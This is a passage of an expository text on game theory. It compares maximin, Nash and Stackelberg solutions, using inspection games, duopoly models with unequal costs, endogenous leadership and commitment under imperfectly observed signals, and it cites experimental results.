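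Ismail's "trick", the dominated option that cuts Alfa's security level from 3 to −1, raises a different problem. If Alfa keeps using his old maximin strategy, he has to trust Beta not to use the trick, but maximin was attractive because it didn't require him to trust her.

Experiments haven't settled the dispute. In *An experimental investigation of unprofitable games*, Morgan and Sefton (2002) found that neither the maximin nor the Nash solution accounted for more than 53% of choices.

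### Which games are unprofitable?

Manfred Holler characterised the unprofitable games with two strategies per player in 1990. Holler and Klose-Ullmann explain in *Mixed Strategies and Expected Utility* (2020) that if the equilibrium and maximin solutions are both mixed, they give the same payoffs, although the strategies usually differ.

If the row player's maximin strategy has to be mixed, it must earn the same amount, *v*, against both columns. Otherwise he could raise his guarantee by moving some probability to the row that does better against the worse column. So this strategy also earns *v* against the column player's equilibrium mixture. But that mixture makes him indifferent between his rows, so every strategy earns his equilibrium payoff, *N*, against it. Therefore *v* = *N*.

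*Some interesting properties of maximin strategies* (Pruzhansky, 2011) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for the maximin and equilibrium payoffs to be equal in larger games with completely mixed equilibria, including games with more than two players. With two players, the argument above still works if a maximin strategy earns the same against every pure strategy of the opponent. Conversely, if the two payoffs are equal, a maximin strategy must earn the same against every pure strategy. In a completely mixed equilibrium, *N* is the average of what the maximin strategy earns against the opponent's pure strategies, weighted by the opponent's equilibrium probabilities, which are all positive. None of these payoffs is below *v*, so their average can equal *v* only if every one of them equals *v*.

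In the inspection game, only the buyer meets this condition. Complying always gives her 0, which is her Nash payoff. Inspecting gives the company −1 or −6, depending on what she does, so its guarantee of −6 is below its Nash payoff of −2. The buyer's maximin strategy is pure, so the strategy doesn't have to be mixed as long as its payoff is constant.

Hargreaves Heap and Seven give another test that works for any equilibrium. A player's Nash payoff equals the security level exactly when the opponent's equilibrium strategy is also a minimax strategy. In Harsanyi's example, the column player chooses Left half the time in equilibrium, as she would if she only wanted to minimize the row player's payoff. In the inspection game, the buyer would have to cheat every time to hold the company to −6, but in equilibrium she cheats only one time in five.

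Pruzhansky, in *A Discussion of Maximin*, defends maximin in games with mixed equilibria both as advice and as a description of behaviour.

### When caution pays both players more

In all these examples, the guarantee at best equals the Nash payoff. But a cautious player usually gets more than the guarantee, and Hargreaves Heap and Seven look for games in which two cautious players both get more than they would in equilibrium. In one of their examples, the players have the same three strategies, and the game is symmetric, so we need only the row player's payoffs:

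| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **x** | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| **y** | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| **z** | 8 | 4 | 3 |

In the only Nash equilibrium, each player chooses x, y and z with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and each gets 5.75. The maximin strategy is to choose y with probability 5/8 and z with probability 3/8. It guarantees 5.5, less than the equilibrium payoff, but if both players use it, each gets 6.125.

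Two cautious players do better than two equilibrium players because they happen to choose y together more often. This gives each of them 8, and it happens 39% of the time, compared with 6% in equilibrium. They would do better still if both always chose y, but that isn't an equilibrium, because either player could earn 9 by switching to x.

Hargreaves Heap and Seven use this game to challenge an argument made by the economists Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman in the 1950s, that competition weeds out firms that don't behave as if they were maximising their profits. If that also applied to games, people who always played maximin should gradually disappear. Suppose a population contains only maximin players and equilibrium players, who meet at random. Both types get 5.75 against an equilibrium player. Against a maximin player, a maximin player gets 6.125 and an equilibrium player gets 5.625.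 So maximin players always earn more on average, and equilibrium players can't invade a population of them.

But the result depends on which types are in the population. A newcomer who always chooses y gets 7.625 against a maximin player, more than the 6.125 that maximin players get against each other, and so could invade. The maximin player gets 6.5 against the newcomer, also more than 6.125, so the newcomer doesn't hurt maximin players at first.

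Hargreaves Heap and Seven give an example in which the cautious player does better than the opponent who exploits the caution. Each player's payoffs against x, y and z are (1, 2, 7) for choosing x, (9, 5, 3) for y and (8, 4, 6) for z, and the players use only pure strategies. The only equilibrium is for both to choose y, which gives each of them 5. The cautious, maximin choice is z, which gives each of them 6 if both choose it. The best response to z is x, which earns 7, but the player who chose z then gets 8. Mutual caution is still not stable, because a player who expects the other to choose z gains by switching to x.

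### The same incentives with a different ranking

These examples might be rare. To find out how much they depend on the details of the payoffs, Hargreaves Heap and Seven compare *strategically equivalent* games, which differ only in amounts added to a player's payoffs according to the opponent's action. These additions leave the equilibria unchanged but can change the security levels and the maximin strategies.

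Their first theorem is that any equilibrium of any two-player game can be made unprofitable in this way without changing what it pays. We can do this to the inspection game by subtracting 1 from the company's payoffs when the buyer complies and adding 4 when she cheats:

| | Inspectee complies | Inspectee cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspector does not inspect** | −1, 0 | −6, 10 |
| **Inspector inspects** | −2, 0 | −2, −90 |

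The company still gains 4 by inspecting a cheat and loses 1 by inspecting an honest buyer. In equilibrium, the company still inspects one time in ten and the buyer cheats one time in five, with payoffs of −2 for the company and 0 for the buyer. But inspecting now guarantees the company −2 instead of −6, so neither player expects more from the equilibrium than from playing safe.

The same method works in general. For each player, we pick a pure strategy that is a best response to the opponent's equilibrium strategy, then adjust the player's payoffs for each of the opponent's actions until that strategy always earns *N*. No other strategy can guarantee more, because none earns more than *N* against the opponent's equilibrium strategy.

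Strategic equivalence can also reverse the ranking of caution and equilibrium. Both of these games are strategically equivalent to the symmetric game in which mutual maximin pays 6.125, and the table again shows only the row player's payoffs:

| | Game A: x | Game A: y | Game A: z | Game B: x | Game B: y | Game B: z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **x** | 3 | 12 | 3 | 3 | 13 | 2 |
| **y** | 0 | 11 | 10 | 0 | 12 | 9 |
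| **z** | 4 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 8 | 5 |

In both games, the only equilibrium has the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 and gives each player 5.25. The only maximin strategy is z, which guarantees 4. No strategy can guarantee more, because none gets more than 4 against x. If both players choose z, each gets 6 in Game A but 5 in Game B. So a game's best responses, Nash payoffs, maximin strategies and security levels don't always determine whether the players would be better off both being cautious than in equilibrium.

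Hargreaves Heap and Seven also characterise when payoffs can be chosen so that a maximin pair is strictly better for both players than a given equilibrium. This is always possible if both players mix in the equilibrium and at least one of them has three or more strategies. For each player, we choose a strategy that is a best response to some action of the opponent and make that action the strategy's worst case, which fixes the player's guarantee. We can then raise the player's payoffs against the opponent's cautious choice as much as we like without changing the worst case. In equilibrium, the player gains less from this because the opponent makes the cautious choice only some of the time, and we can subtract a constant to leave the equilibrium payoff unchanged.

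### Why two strategies each are not enough

Hargreaves Heap and Seven prove that if both players have only two strategies, a maximin pair can never be strictly better for both players than every equilibrium. Chicken comes close, because if both drivers swerve, each gets 2, more than the 1.5 they get in the mixed equilibrium. But in each pure equilibrium, one driver gets 3. In the inspection game, mutual caution gives the company more than it gets in equilibrium and the buyer the same.

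To see why, suppose a maximin pair gave both players more than every equilibrium. Every equilibrium pays each player at least their security level, so both players would also get more than they can guarantee. The row player's maximin strategy must then earn more against one column, which we call Left, than against the other. Likewise, the column player's maximin strategy must earn more against one row, which we call Top.

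The row player gets only his security level against Right, so Top must be at least as good for him as Bottom there. Otherwise he could raise his guarantee by choosing Top a little less often. For the same reason, Left must be at least as good for the column player as Right when he chooses Bottom. There are now three possibilities:

- If Bottom is better for him than Top against Left, then Bottom and Left form an equilibrium. It gives him his highest payoff in the Left column, which is at least what he gets from the maximin pair.
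- If Right is better for her than Left against Top, then Top and Right form an equilibrium that gives her at least as much as the maximin pair.
- Otherwise, Top and Left form an equilibrium that gives both of them at least as much.

Each possibility contradicts the assumption that both players do strictly better by being cautious.

One more strategy for one player is enough to change this:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
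|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 3, 3 | 1, 3 | 0, 4 |

In the only equilibrium, the row player chooses each row with probability 1/2, and the column player chooses Left and Right with probability 1/2 each. He expects a payoff of 1.5 and she expects 2. His maximin strategy is to choose Top with probability 1/3, and hers is to always choose Left. If both play their maximin strategies, each expects 7/3, which is more than either gets in equilibrium.

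Left weakly dominates Middle for the column player, so she never needs to choose Middle. But because she could choose it, a cautious row player chooses Bottom more often, which is better for both when she chooses Left. Without Middle, he would choose Top three times in four, and two cautious players would get only 1.5 each. Adding Middle therefore lowers his guarantee from 1.5 to 2/3 but raises what he gets when both are cautious.

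This result is much more fragile than the one for the unprofitable games. If the column player expects him to be cautious, she can choose Right and get 8/3 instead of 7/3. He then gets 2/3, less than his Nash payoff. In Harsanyi's example, by contrast, a cautious player gets at least the Nash payoff whatever the opponent does.

Hargreaves Heap and Seven prove that strict dominance by a maximin pair persists under sufficiently small changes to the payoffs in this game. It therefore occurs on a non-empty open set of games, which has positive volume in the space of all payoff tables of that size. Such a set exists if and only if both players have at least two strategies and at least one has three or more. The opposite ranking, in which an equilibrium is strictly better for both players than any maximin pair, also occurs on a non-empty open set, and it needs only two strategies per player.

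Hargreaves Heap and Seven count all 60,480 different symmetric games in which each player has three strategies and ranks the nine outcomes from 1 to 9 without ties. They consider only pure strategies. A third of the games have exactly one equilibrium. Among these, the maximin pair is the equilibrium in 72.7% of cases, strictly better than the equilibrium for both players in 3.9%, and strictly worse for both in 23.4%. So caution usually makes no difference in these games, and when it does, it is about six times as likely to hurt both players as to help both. These percentages treat every ranking as equally likely, which may not hold in real conflicts.

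In some economic models, two cautious players always do better than in equilibrium. Suppose two players each have 100 units of resources to divide between arms and butter, and then share all the butter in proportion to their arms. In equilibrium, each spends 50 on arms and gets 50 units of butter. A cautious player prepares for the worst case, in which the opponent spends everything on arms. There would then be little butter to share, so the cautious player spends only 41.4 on arms. If both players do this, each gets 58.6 units of butter. But a player who expects the other to spend 41.4 does best by spending 49.6. That player then gets 59.4 units of butter, and the cautious opponent gets only 49.6.

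## What do the three solutions predict for two firms with unequal costs, and which firm leads?

Von Stackelberg developed his solution for two firms that sell the same product. Suppose firm 1 can make a unit for 8 and firm 2 for 11. They choose outputs *q*₁ and *q*₂, and the market then sets the price at

*p* = max(0, 20 − *q*₁ − *q*₂).

Each firm wants to maximize its profit, which is its output times the difference between the price and its unit cost. Both firms know the price formula and both costs. Each firm can choose any output, so it has infinitely many pure strategies and the game doesn't fit in a table, but we can still work out all three solutions.

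### Maximin: produce nothing

If firm 1 produces anything, firm 2 could produce 20 units and push the price down to 0, and firm 1 would lose 8 on every unit. Producing nothing guarantees a profit of 0, while any other strategy could lead to a loss, so firm 1's maximin output and security level are both 0. The same is true of firm 2.

Flooding the market would cost firm 2 at least 220. If firm 1 produces nothing, firm 2's most profitable output is 4.5, and any higher output earns it less than 4.5 would, whatever firm 1 does. If firm 1 is sure that firm 2 is rational, it can rule out firm 2 producing more than 4.5 and guarantee itself about 14.06 by producing 3.75.

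### Simultaneous choice: the Cournot equilibrium

Firm 1's profit is (12 − *q*₂ − *q*₁)*q*₁, where 12 is 20 minus its unit cost. This is 0 when *q*₁ is 0 or 12 − *q*₂, and highest halfway between them. Firm 2's profit works the same way, with 9 in place of 12. The firms' best responses, which economists call *reaction functions*, are therefore

*q*₁ = (12 − *q*₂)/2 and *q*₂ = (9 − *q*₁)/2,

or 0 if the formula gives a negative number. Both equations hold only when *q*₁ = 5 and *q*₂ = 2. This is the Nash equilibrium, which economists call the *Cournot equilibrium* in games of this kind. The price is 13, and the profits are 25 and 4.

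Repeated deletion of dominated outputs leads to the same outputs. Firm 1 never produces more than 6, and firm 2 never more than 4.5. Because each firm knows the other's limit, firm 1 produces at least 3.75 and firm 2 at least 1.5. Firm 1 then produces at most 5.25 and firm 2 at most 2.625, and further rounds narrow the ranges to 5 and 2. Common knowledge of rationality therefore determines both outputs here, whereas it rules out nothing in the inspection game.

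### Stackelberg: one firm commits first

If firm 1 leads, it knows that firm 2 will reply with (9 − *q*₁)/2. Its profit is therefore *q*₁(15 − *q*₁)/2, which is highest at *q*₁ = 7.5. If firm 2 leads, its profit is *q*₂(6 − *q*₂)/2, which is highest at *q*₂ = 3.

| | Firm 1's output | Firm 2's output | Price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both play maximin** | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
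| **Simultaneous (Cournot)** | 5 | 2 | 13 | 25 | 4 |
| **Firm 1 leads** | 7.5 | 0.75 | 11.75 | 28.125 | 0.5625 |
| **Firm 2 leads** | 4.5 | 3 | 12.5 | 20.25 | 4.5 |

*Endogenous Stackelberg Leadership* (van Damme and Hurkens, 1996), a study of which firm will lead, gives the general formulas. Let *a*ᵢ be the highest price anyone would pay minus firm *i*'s unit cost, so *a*₁ = 12 and *a*₂ = 9 here.

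| | Output of firm *i* | Profit of firm *i* |
|---|---|---|
| **Simultaneous** | (2*a*ᵢ − *a*ⱼ)/3 | (2*a*ᵢ − *a*ⱼ)²/9 |
| **Firm *i* leads** | (2*a*ᵢ − *a*ⱼ)/2 | (2*a*ᵢ − *a*ⱼ)²/8 |
| **Firm *i* follows** | (3*a*ᵢ − 2*a*ⱼ)/4 | (3*a*ᵢ − 2*a*ⱼ)²/16 |

These formulas apply as long as the costs are close enough that the leader doesn't drive the follower out of the market. The leader then produces one and a half times its Cournot output and earns an eighth more than its Cournot profit. The follower can lose a much larger share of its Cournot profit than the leader gains. When firm 1 leads, firm 2 loses 86%.

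Firm 1's output of 7.5 is not a best response to firm 2's output of 0.75. If firm 1 could change its output after firm 2 had chosen, it would cut it to 5.625 and earn 31.64. So firm 2 will produce only 0.75 if it believes that firm 1 can't change its output.

In a generic payoff table, a leader can earn more than every Nash payoff only by randomising. Here a pure commitment is enough, because each extra unit that firm 1 makes lowers firm 2's output by half a unit. As long as the price stays above 0, firm 2's reply depends only on firm 1's average output, and randomising around that average lowers firm 1's expected profit.

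The three solutions would coincide if each firm cared only about the difference between its profit and its rival's, because the game would then be zero-sum. Satoh and Tanaka (2017), in *Maximin and minimax strategies in two-players game with two strategic variables*, show that the solutions also coincide for such firms when their products are differentiated, whether they choose outputs or prices. In our example, firm 1 would produce 6 and firm 2 would produce 4.5, and the price would be 9.5. Firm 2 would lose 1.5 on every unit, and its profit would be 15.75 below firm 1's, but the gap would be 36 if it produced nothing.

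### What changes when firms choose prices?

Suppose instead that the firms sell similar but not identical products and choose prices. Each firm sells 20 units, minus its own price, plus half of its rival's price. The costs are still 8 and 11. The best responses are now

*p*₁ = 14 + *p*₂/4 and *p*₂ = 15.5 + *p*₁/4.

The worst case for either firm is that the other gives its product away. Firm 1 then does best at a price of 14, which guarantees it 36, and firm 2 does best at 15.5, which guarantees it 20.25. A cautious firm therefore stays in business in this game. The Nash and Stackelberg solutions, rounded, are:

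| | Firm 1's price | Firm 2's price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Simultaneous** | 19.07 | 20.27 | 122.5 | 85.9 |
| **Firm 1 leads** | 19.86 | 20.46 | 123.0 | 89.6 |
| **Firm 2 leads** | 19.23 | 20.93 | 126.2 | 86.3 |

As in the output game, each firm earns more as leader than in simultaneous play. But each earns even more as follower.

When the firms have equal costs, the follower earns more than the leader. The leader raises its price above the Nash price because its rival will then raise its own. The follower's best response is a price slightly below the leader's. Matching the leader's price would give both firms the same profit, but the follower earns more by undercutting, which takes customers from the leader.

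When firms choose outputs, their reaction functions slope down. If one firm produces more, the other's best response is to produce less, so outputs are *strategic substitutes*. When firms choose prices, the reaction functions slope up. If one firm raises its price, the other's best response is to raise its own, so prices are *strategic complements*. These terms, from Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer's *Multimarket Oligopoly*, describe the firms' choices rather than their products, which are substitutes for buyers in both games. Esther Gal-Or proved in 1985 that when two identical players move in turn, the first earns more than the second if the reaction functions slope down, and less if they slope up.

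Von Stengel (2010), in *Follower payoffs in symmetric duopoly games*, proves that the follower in a symmetric duopoly earns either more than the leader or less than it would in simultaneous play. The proof assumes that the game has only one symmetric equilibrium, and that a player who replies optimally always gains, or always loses, when the other chooses a higher number. For example, if both firms in the output game had a cost of 8, each would earn 16 in simultaneous play, while a leader would earn 18 and a follower 9.

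Unequal costs can reverse the advantage of following in price competition. *Second-mover advantage and price leadership in Bertrand duopoly* (Amir and Stepanova, 2006) shows that a firm with a large enough cost advantage earns more by leading than by following. If firm 2's cost were 30 instead of 11, firm 1 would earn 185.8 as leader and 185.2 as follower.

### What if both firms try to lead?

In the output game, each firm wants to lead and neither wants to follow. If both commit to their leader outputs, 7.5 and 3, the price falls to 9.5. Firm 1 earns 11.25 and firm 2 loses 4.5. Each is worse off than if it had followed. Schelling pointed out in 1960 that a player may decide not to commit for fear that the other will too.

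Von Stackelberg thought theory couldn't determine in general which firm would win a contest for leadership, but he worked out one example. The firms had unit costs of 2 and 1.5 and fixed costs of 500 and 600. If both insisted on leading, the first would lose 593.75 and the second 487.50, so he expected the second to hold out longer and become the leader. Van Damme and Hurkens point out that the same reasoning would favour the first firm if the second had much higher fixed costs. For example, with a fixed cost of 800, the second firm would lose 687.50. But fixed costs don't affect how much either firm gains by leading.

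### Letting the firms choose when to move

In 1990, Jonathan Hamilton and Steven Slutsky proposed adding a stage to the game so that the players decide the order of moves. They studied two versions, which give different results for the output game.

In the first version, called *observable delay*, each firm announces whether it will produce early or late, and the announcements are binding. The firms then choose their outputs in the announced order, or simultaneously if they picked the same period.

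| | Firm 2 early | Firm 2 late |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 early** | 25, 4 | 28.125, 0.5625 |
| **Firm 1 late** | 20.25, 4.5 | 25, 4 |

Producing early strictly dominates producing late for both firms, so they play the Cournot equilibrium, even though each would like to lead. *Stackelberg versus Cournot equilibrium* (1999) finds that simultaneous play is the usual result in output duopolies, but that some conditions on demand and costs lead to sequential play. In the price game, observable delay has two pure equilibria, one with each firm as leader, and each firm prefers the one in which the other leads.

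In the second version, called *action commitment*, each firm either commits to an output in the first period or waits. A firm that waits sees whether the other has committed, and to what output, before it chooses its own. A firm that commits doesn't know whether the other is committing at the same time.

This version has three equilibria in pure strategies. Firm 1 can commit to 7.5 while firm 2 waits, firm 2 can commit to 3 while firm 1 waits, or both can commit to their Cournot outputs. Hamilton and Slutsky dismissed the third because committing to the Cournot output is weakly dominated by waiting. If firm 2 waits, firm 1 gets 25 whether it commits to 5 or also waits. If firm 2 commits to anything other than 2, firm 1 does better by waiting, because it can then choose its best response.

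This argument assumes that if both firms wait, they will play the Cournot equilibrium in the second period. Van Damme and Hurkens (1993) object in *Commitment Robust Equilibria and Endogenous Timing* that if firm 2 might produce too much by mistake, firm 1 could be better off having committed to 5. They accept that the assumption has some justification in this duopoly, because repeatedly deleting dominated outputs leaves only the Cournot outputs.

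### Why the low-cost firm leads

Two equilibria remain, and van Damme and Hurkens choose between them by risk dominance, the criterion that also favours hunting hares in the Stag Hunt. Suppose each firm can only commit to its leader output or wait:

| | Firm 2 commits to 3 | Firm 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 commits to 7.5** | 11.25, −4.5 | 28.125, 0.5625 |
| **Firm 1 waits** | 20.25, 4.5 | 25, 4 |

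In the equilibrium where firm 1 leads, firm 1 would lose 3.125 by switching and firm 2 would lose 5.0625, so the product of their losses is about 15.8. In the equilibrium where firm 2 leads, firm 1 would lose 9 by switching and firm 2 would lose 0.5, so the product is 4.5. The equilibrium where the low-cost firm leads risk-dominates the other because its product is larger.

This table leaves out all the other outputs a firm could commit to, and such shortcuts can give the wrong answer. So van Damme and Hurkens also apply Harsanyi and Selten's full definition of risk dominance to the whole game. Each firm starts out unsure which of the two equilibria its rival has in mind. Firm 1 does better by committing than by waiting if it thinks the chance that firm 2 will commit to 3 is below 53%. Firm 2 does better by committing only if it thinks the chance that firm 1 will commit to 7.5 is below 11%.

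Neither firm knows how likely the other thinks each equilibrium is. Harsanyi and Selten treat every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, so firm 2 initially expects firm 1 to commit with probability 0.53, and firm 1 expects firm 2 to commit with probability 0.11. Given these expectations, firm 1's best response is to commit and firm 2's is to wait. The *tracing procedure* then gradually replaces the initial expectations with what each firm would do. Neither firm ever has a reason to switch, so firm 1 ends up as leader. If the costs are closer together, both firms plan to commit at first, and the high-cost firm is the first to switch to waiting.

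Consumers are also better off, and the firms' combined profit is higher, when the low-cost firm leads. Total output is 8.25 and total profit is 28.69 when firm 1 leads, compared with 7.5 and 24.75 when firm 2 leads.

The price game has the same leader for a different reason. Both firms would rather follow, but van Damme and Hurkens (2004), in *Endogenous Price Leadership*, prove that the low-cost firm will lead. In our example, firm 2 gains 3.3 by following instead of leading, while firm 1 gains 3.1, so firm 2 is willing to wait longer. The shortcut does give the wrong answer here, because the product of the losses is about 0.15 if firm 2 leads and only 0.12 if firm 1 leads. A two-by-two table leaves out the option of committing to a price between the follower price and the leader price, which is safer than waiting or committing to the leader price when a firm is unsure what its rival will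 do.

If the firms' costs are close enough, the high-cost firm earns more than the low-cost firm because it follows. Total profits are again higher when the low-cost firm leads, but this time consumers are worse off. In an experiment with this game, *Endogenous Price Leadership with Asymmetric Costs* (2019) found that low-cost firms did commit more often, but only 40% to 57% of observations were consistent with equilibrium.

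### Which equilibria survive when either player can commit?

The Cournot equilibrium looks doubtful if firms can commit, since each would rather move first. Rosenthal (1991), in *A note on robustness of equilibria with respect to commitment opportunities*, turned this into a test for any two-player game. A Nash equilibrium is *commitment-robust* if it is also a subgame perfect equilibrium outcome both when the first player leads and when the second does. In the stag hunt, hunting the stag together passes the test because either hunter would choose it as leader. Hunting hares fails, and so do the Cournot equilibrium, all three equilibria of Chicken and the equilibrium of the inspection game.

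Van Damme and Hurkens object that Rosenthal's test compares simultaneous play with games in which the leader is fixed in advance. If both players can commit, each may hold back for fear that the other will commit too, and they may end up in the original equilibrium. Van Damme and Hurkens therefore ask which equilibria are *viable*, meaning they are also equilibrium outcomes of Hamilton and Slutsky's action-commitment game, where players can commit only to pure strategies.

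They prove that in a generic game, a mixed equilibrium is viable only if neither player would gain by leading with a pure strategy. If one player commits to the result of a random draw, the other does better by waiting to see it. But if both wait, a player who would gain by leading should commit instead. In the inspection game, the company would rather commit to inspecting everyone, so the mixed equilibrium isn't viable. The mixed equilibrium of matching pennies is viable because the leader would always lose.

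Pure equilibria are much harder to eliminate. Suppose two players each get 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and 0 otherwise. Both would choose A as leader, but committing to B is a best response for a player who expects the other to commit to B. Van Damme and Hurkens can rule out the equilibrium in which both commit to B if the players are sure that they would both choose B in the second period. A player then loses nothing by waiting instead of committing to B, because a player who waits can match any commitment. So neither player needs to fear that the other will commit to B, and each can safely commit to A. Van Damme and Hurkens also reach this conclusion with solution concepts inspired by evolution, but these are much more restrictive than Nash equilibrium.

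### Does an added stage settle who leads?

Leonardos and Melolidakis argue that a larger game built on top of the original one has its own rules and assumptions, and that it isn't clear why we should prefer it to the original. Its results do depend heavily on those rules. Letting the firms announce when they will produce leads to the Cournot equilibrium, whereas letting them commit to outputs leads to a Stackelberg solution. Fonseca, Müller and Normann (2005), in *Endogenous timing in duopoly*, found that the announcement game doesn't predict behaviour well, since many of their subjects chose to produce late.

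In the output game, which firm leads also depends on the number of chances to commit. If there are two chances before the final period, firm 1 knows that it will lead if nobody commits at the first, so it waits. Firm 2 knows this too, so it commits to 3 immediately and gets 4.5 instead of 0.5625. With three chances firm 1 leads again, and the leader keeps alternating as chances are added. Van Damme and Hurkens conclude that the model does not describe commitment well when there are several chances. In the price game, extra chances make no difference, because both firms wait until the last one and the low-cost firm then commits.

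The result also depends on whether firms can change their output after first choosing it. In Garth Saloner's 1987 model, firms can add to their first-period output in the second period but can't reduce it. Many outcomes are then possible, from firm 1's Stackelberg solution, through the Cournot equilibrium, to firm 2's Stackelberg solution. Tore Ellingsen showed in 1995 that only the two Stackelberg solutions survive repeated deletion of weakly dominated strategies. Romano and Yildirim (2005) studied more general games in which players can add to their first choice. Depending on the game, the result may be only the simultaneous-play equilibrium, one or both Stackelberg solutions, or a range of outcomes between them.

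Arthur Robson's 1990 model instead makes it more expensive to move earlier. If both players want to lead, the one who gains more from leading rather than following moves first, just early enough that the other won't pay to move even earlier. In our output game, firm 1 gains 7.875 and firm 2 gains 3.9375, so the low-cost firm leads, and we don't need risk dominance to show it. In price competition, where both would rather follow, the model has two equilibria and gives no basis for choosing between them.

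In Caruana and Einav's model, players can change their minds as often as they like but have to pay each time, so a player becomes committed when changing course would cost too much. The model therefore doesn't have to assume who can commit. With two players and two actions each, it has a unique subgame perfect equilibrium, which doesn't depend on the order of moves. But firms that choose outputs or prices have many more than two actions.

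## Does commitment still pay if it is badly observed or not binding?

Suppose the company announces that it will inspect 11% of its buyers, and a buyer therefore decides to comply. Each inspection then lowers the company's payoff by 1 and achieves nothing, so the company would rather cancel them all and get 0 than −0.11. If the buyer foresees this, the announcement doesn't deter her, and the players are back in the simultaneous game, where the company gets −2.

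Any leader who earns more than every Nash payoff faces the same temptation to back out. The follower is already playing a best response to the commitment, so if the commitment were also a best response to the follower's reply, the two strategies would form a Nash equilibrium and the leader would earn a Nash payoff. In Chicken and the Stag Hunt, the leader's best outcome is an equilibrium, so the leader has no reason to back out.

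Schelling pointed out that a commitment has to be irreversible and that the other player has to learn of it reliably.

### What if the follower might misread the leader's move?

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, kept the assumption that the leader moves first but let the follower see the move imperfectly. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, works through Bagwell's example:

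| | Follower: S | Follower: C |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader: S** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader: C** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

C strictly dominates S for the leader, and the follower's best response is to copy the leader's move. In simultaneous play, both therefore choose C and get 4. If the follower sees the leader's move before choosing, the leader chooses S and gets 5.

Now suppose the follower sees only a signal of the leader's choice, which is wrong 1% of the time. Then the leader cannot always choose S in equilibrium. The follower would expect S, so she would treat a signal of C as an error and choose S anyway, and the leader could switch to C and get 6. If the follower expects C, she ignores the signal in the same way and chooses C, and the leader's best response is C. This is the only equilibrium in pure strategies, even if the signal is wrong only one time in a million.

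Bagwell proved the general result that if any move can produce any signal, and the follower has only one best response to each move, the pure equilibrium outcomes are exactly those of simultaneous play. In Chicken, therefore, the leader's preferred outcome is still an equilibrium, but the one in which the leader swerves becomes possible again.

### An equilibrium close to the leader's favourite outcome

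Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on excluding mixed strategies. Suppose the leader chooses S 99% of the time and C 1% of the time. A C signal is then equally likely to be right (0.01 × 0.99) or wrong (0.99 × 0.01). The follower gains 1 by matching the leader's move, whichever it is, so after a C signal she is indifferent and willing to randomise. If she chooses S 49% of the time after a C signal and always after an S signal, the leader is indifferent too. He gets about 4.99, almost as much as with perfect observation.

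If the signal is wrong with probability ε, the leader chooses S with probability 1 − ε, and the follower responds to a C signal by choosing S with probability

(1 − 4ε) / (2 − 4ε).

This probability falls to 0 when ε reaches 1/4, which agrees with Turocy's finding that the equilibrium exists only if the signal is at least 75% accurate. The leader's payoff falls gradually as the signal gets worse, to 4.875 with 10% errors and 4.5 with 25% errors. In a third equilibrium, with a signal that is 99% accurate, the leader chooses S only 1% of the time and gets about 4.01.

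Bagwell had also worked out these mixed equilibria, but based his conclusion on the pure one. Van Damme and Hurkens argue for the equilibrium close to 5, which they select by combining two of Harsanyi's methods for choosing between equilibria. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) extends the analysis to several leaders and followers. It shows that in generic games, at least one subgame perfect outcome of the noiseless game is close to an equilibrium outcome of the game with a little noise.

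In this equilibrium, the follower pays attention to the signal only because the leader sometimes chooses C. A leader who makes mistakes gives her the same reason without randomising on purpose. If he always tries to choose S but chooses C by mistake 5% of the time, a C signal is about five times as likely to be right as wrong. The follower therefore trusts it, and choosing S becomes the leader's best strategy. Giovanni Maggi showed in 1999 that commitment also keeps its value in pure strategies if the leader has private information.

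The follower may also have to pay to observe the leader. If she is sure what the leader will do, she has no reason to pay, and if she doesn't look, the leader can do something else. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in standard games where firms choose outputs or prices, even a small observation cost makes equilibrium payoffs the same as if the follower couldn't observe the leader at all. Commitment regains its value under *quantal-response equilibrium*, in which players choose better options more often but not always.

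### Do people ignore an imperfect signal?

Huck and Müller (1998, published in a journal in 2000), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested Bagwell's prediction in an experiment with 142 people in Berlin, most of them economics undergraduates. The payoffs in German marks, with the leader's first, were 4.80 and 2.40 if both chose S, 3.20 and 4.80 if both chose C, 6.40 and 3.20 if only the leader chose C, and 1.60 and 0.80 if only the follower chose C. The equilibrium probabilities are the same as in Bagwell's example.

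In the sessions with noise, each leader wrote a choice on a sticker, stuck it inside an envelope and drew one of 100 numbered chips. The chip determined whether the experimenters wrote the true choice or the other one on the outside. The follower read this signal, made a choice and only then opened the envelope. Nobody met the same opponent twice.

| Signal errors | Rounds | Leaders | Chose S in first round | Chose S in last round |
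|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 5 | 20 | 75% | 70% |
| **1%** | 5 | 20 | 65% | 95% |
| **10%** | 5 | 20 | 35% | 70% |
| **10%** | 10 | 11 | 27% | 82% |

When the signal had a 10% chance of being wrong, most leaders began with C, as Bagwell's result predicts, but moved towards S as they gained experience. Followers in the noisy sessions were predictable because they treated the signal as if it were the leader's move. When the signal was S, they chose C in only 16 of 212 cases, although in the pure equilibrium they would always choose C. Leaders seem to have learned this and taken advantage of it.

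Oddly, in the last round, leaders chose S less often when the signal was perfect than when it was wrong 1% of the time. Huck and Müller suspected that leaders were bored. Leaders in the session without noise chose C 23 times, and only three of those choices came after a follower had punished the leader for choosing S.

The experiment is strong evidence against the pure equilibrium, but weaker evidence that people play the mixed one. In the last round, the leaders' choices were statistically compatible with choosing S 99% or 90% of the time, but there were only 20 and 11 leaders. Followers rarely received a C signal in the later rounds, so it is hard to tell whether they randomised after it. Followers who believed every signal would have produced similar results.

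### Can a reputation replace a binding commitment?

A leader who can't bind himself may still keep his word if he will need people to believe him later. Suppose the leader in Bagwell's example meets a new follower every round. Each follower sees all the leader's earlier moves and cares only about her own round. The leader's *discount factor* δ measures his patience. A payoff in the next round is worth δ times as much to him as the same payoff now.

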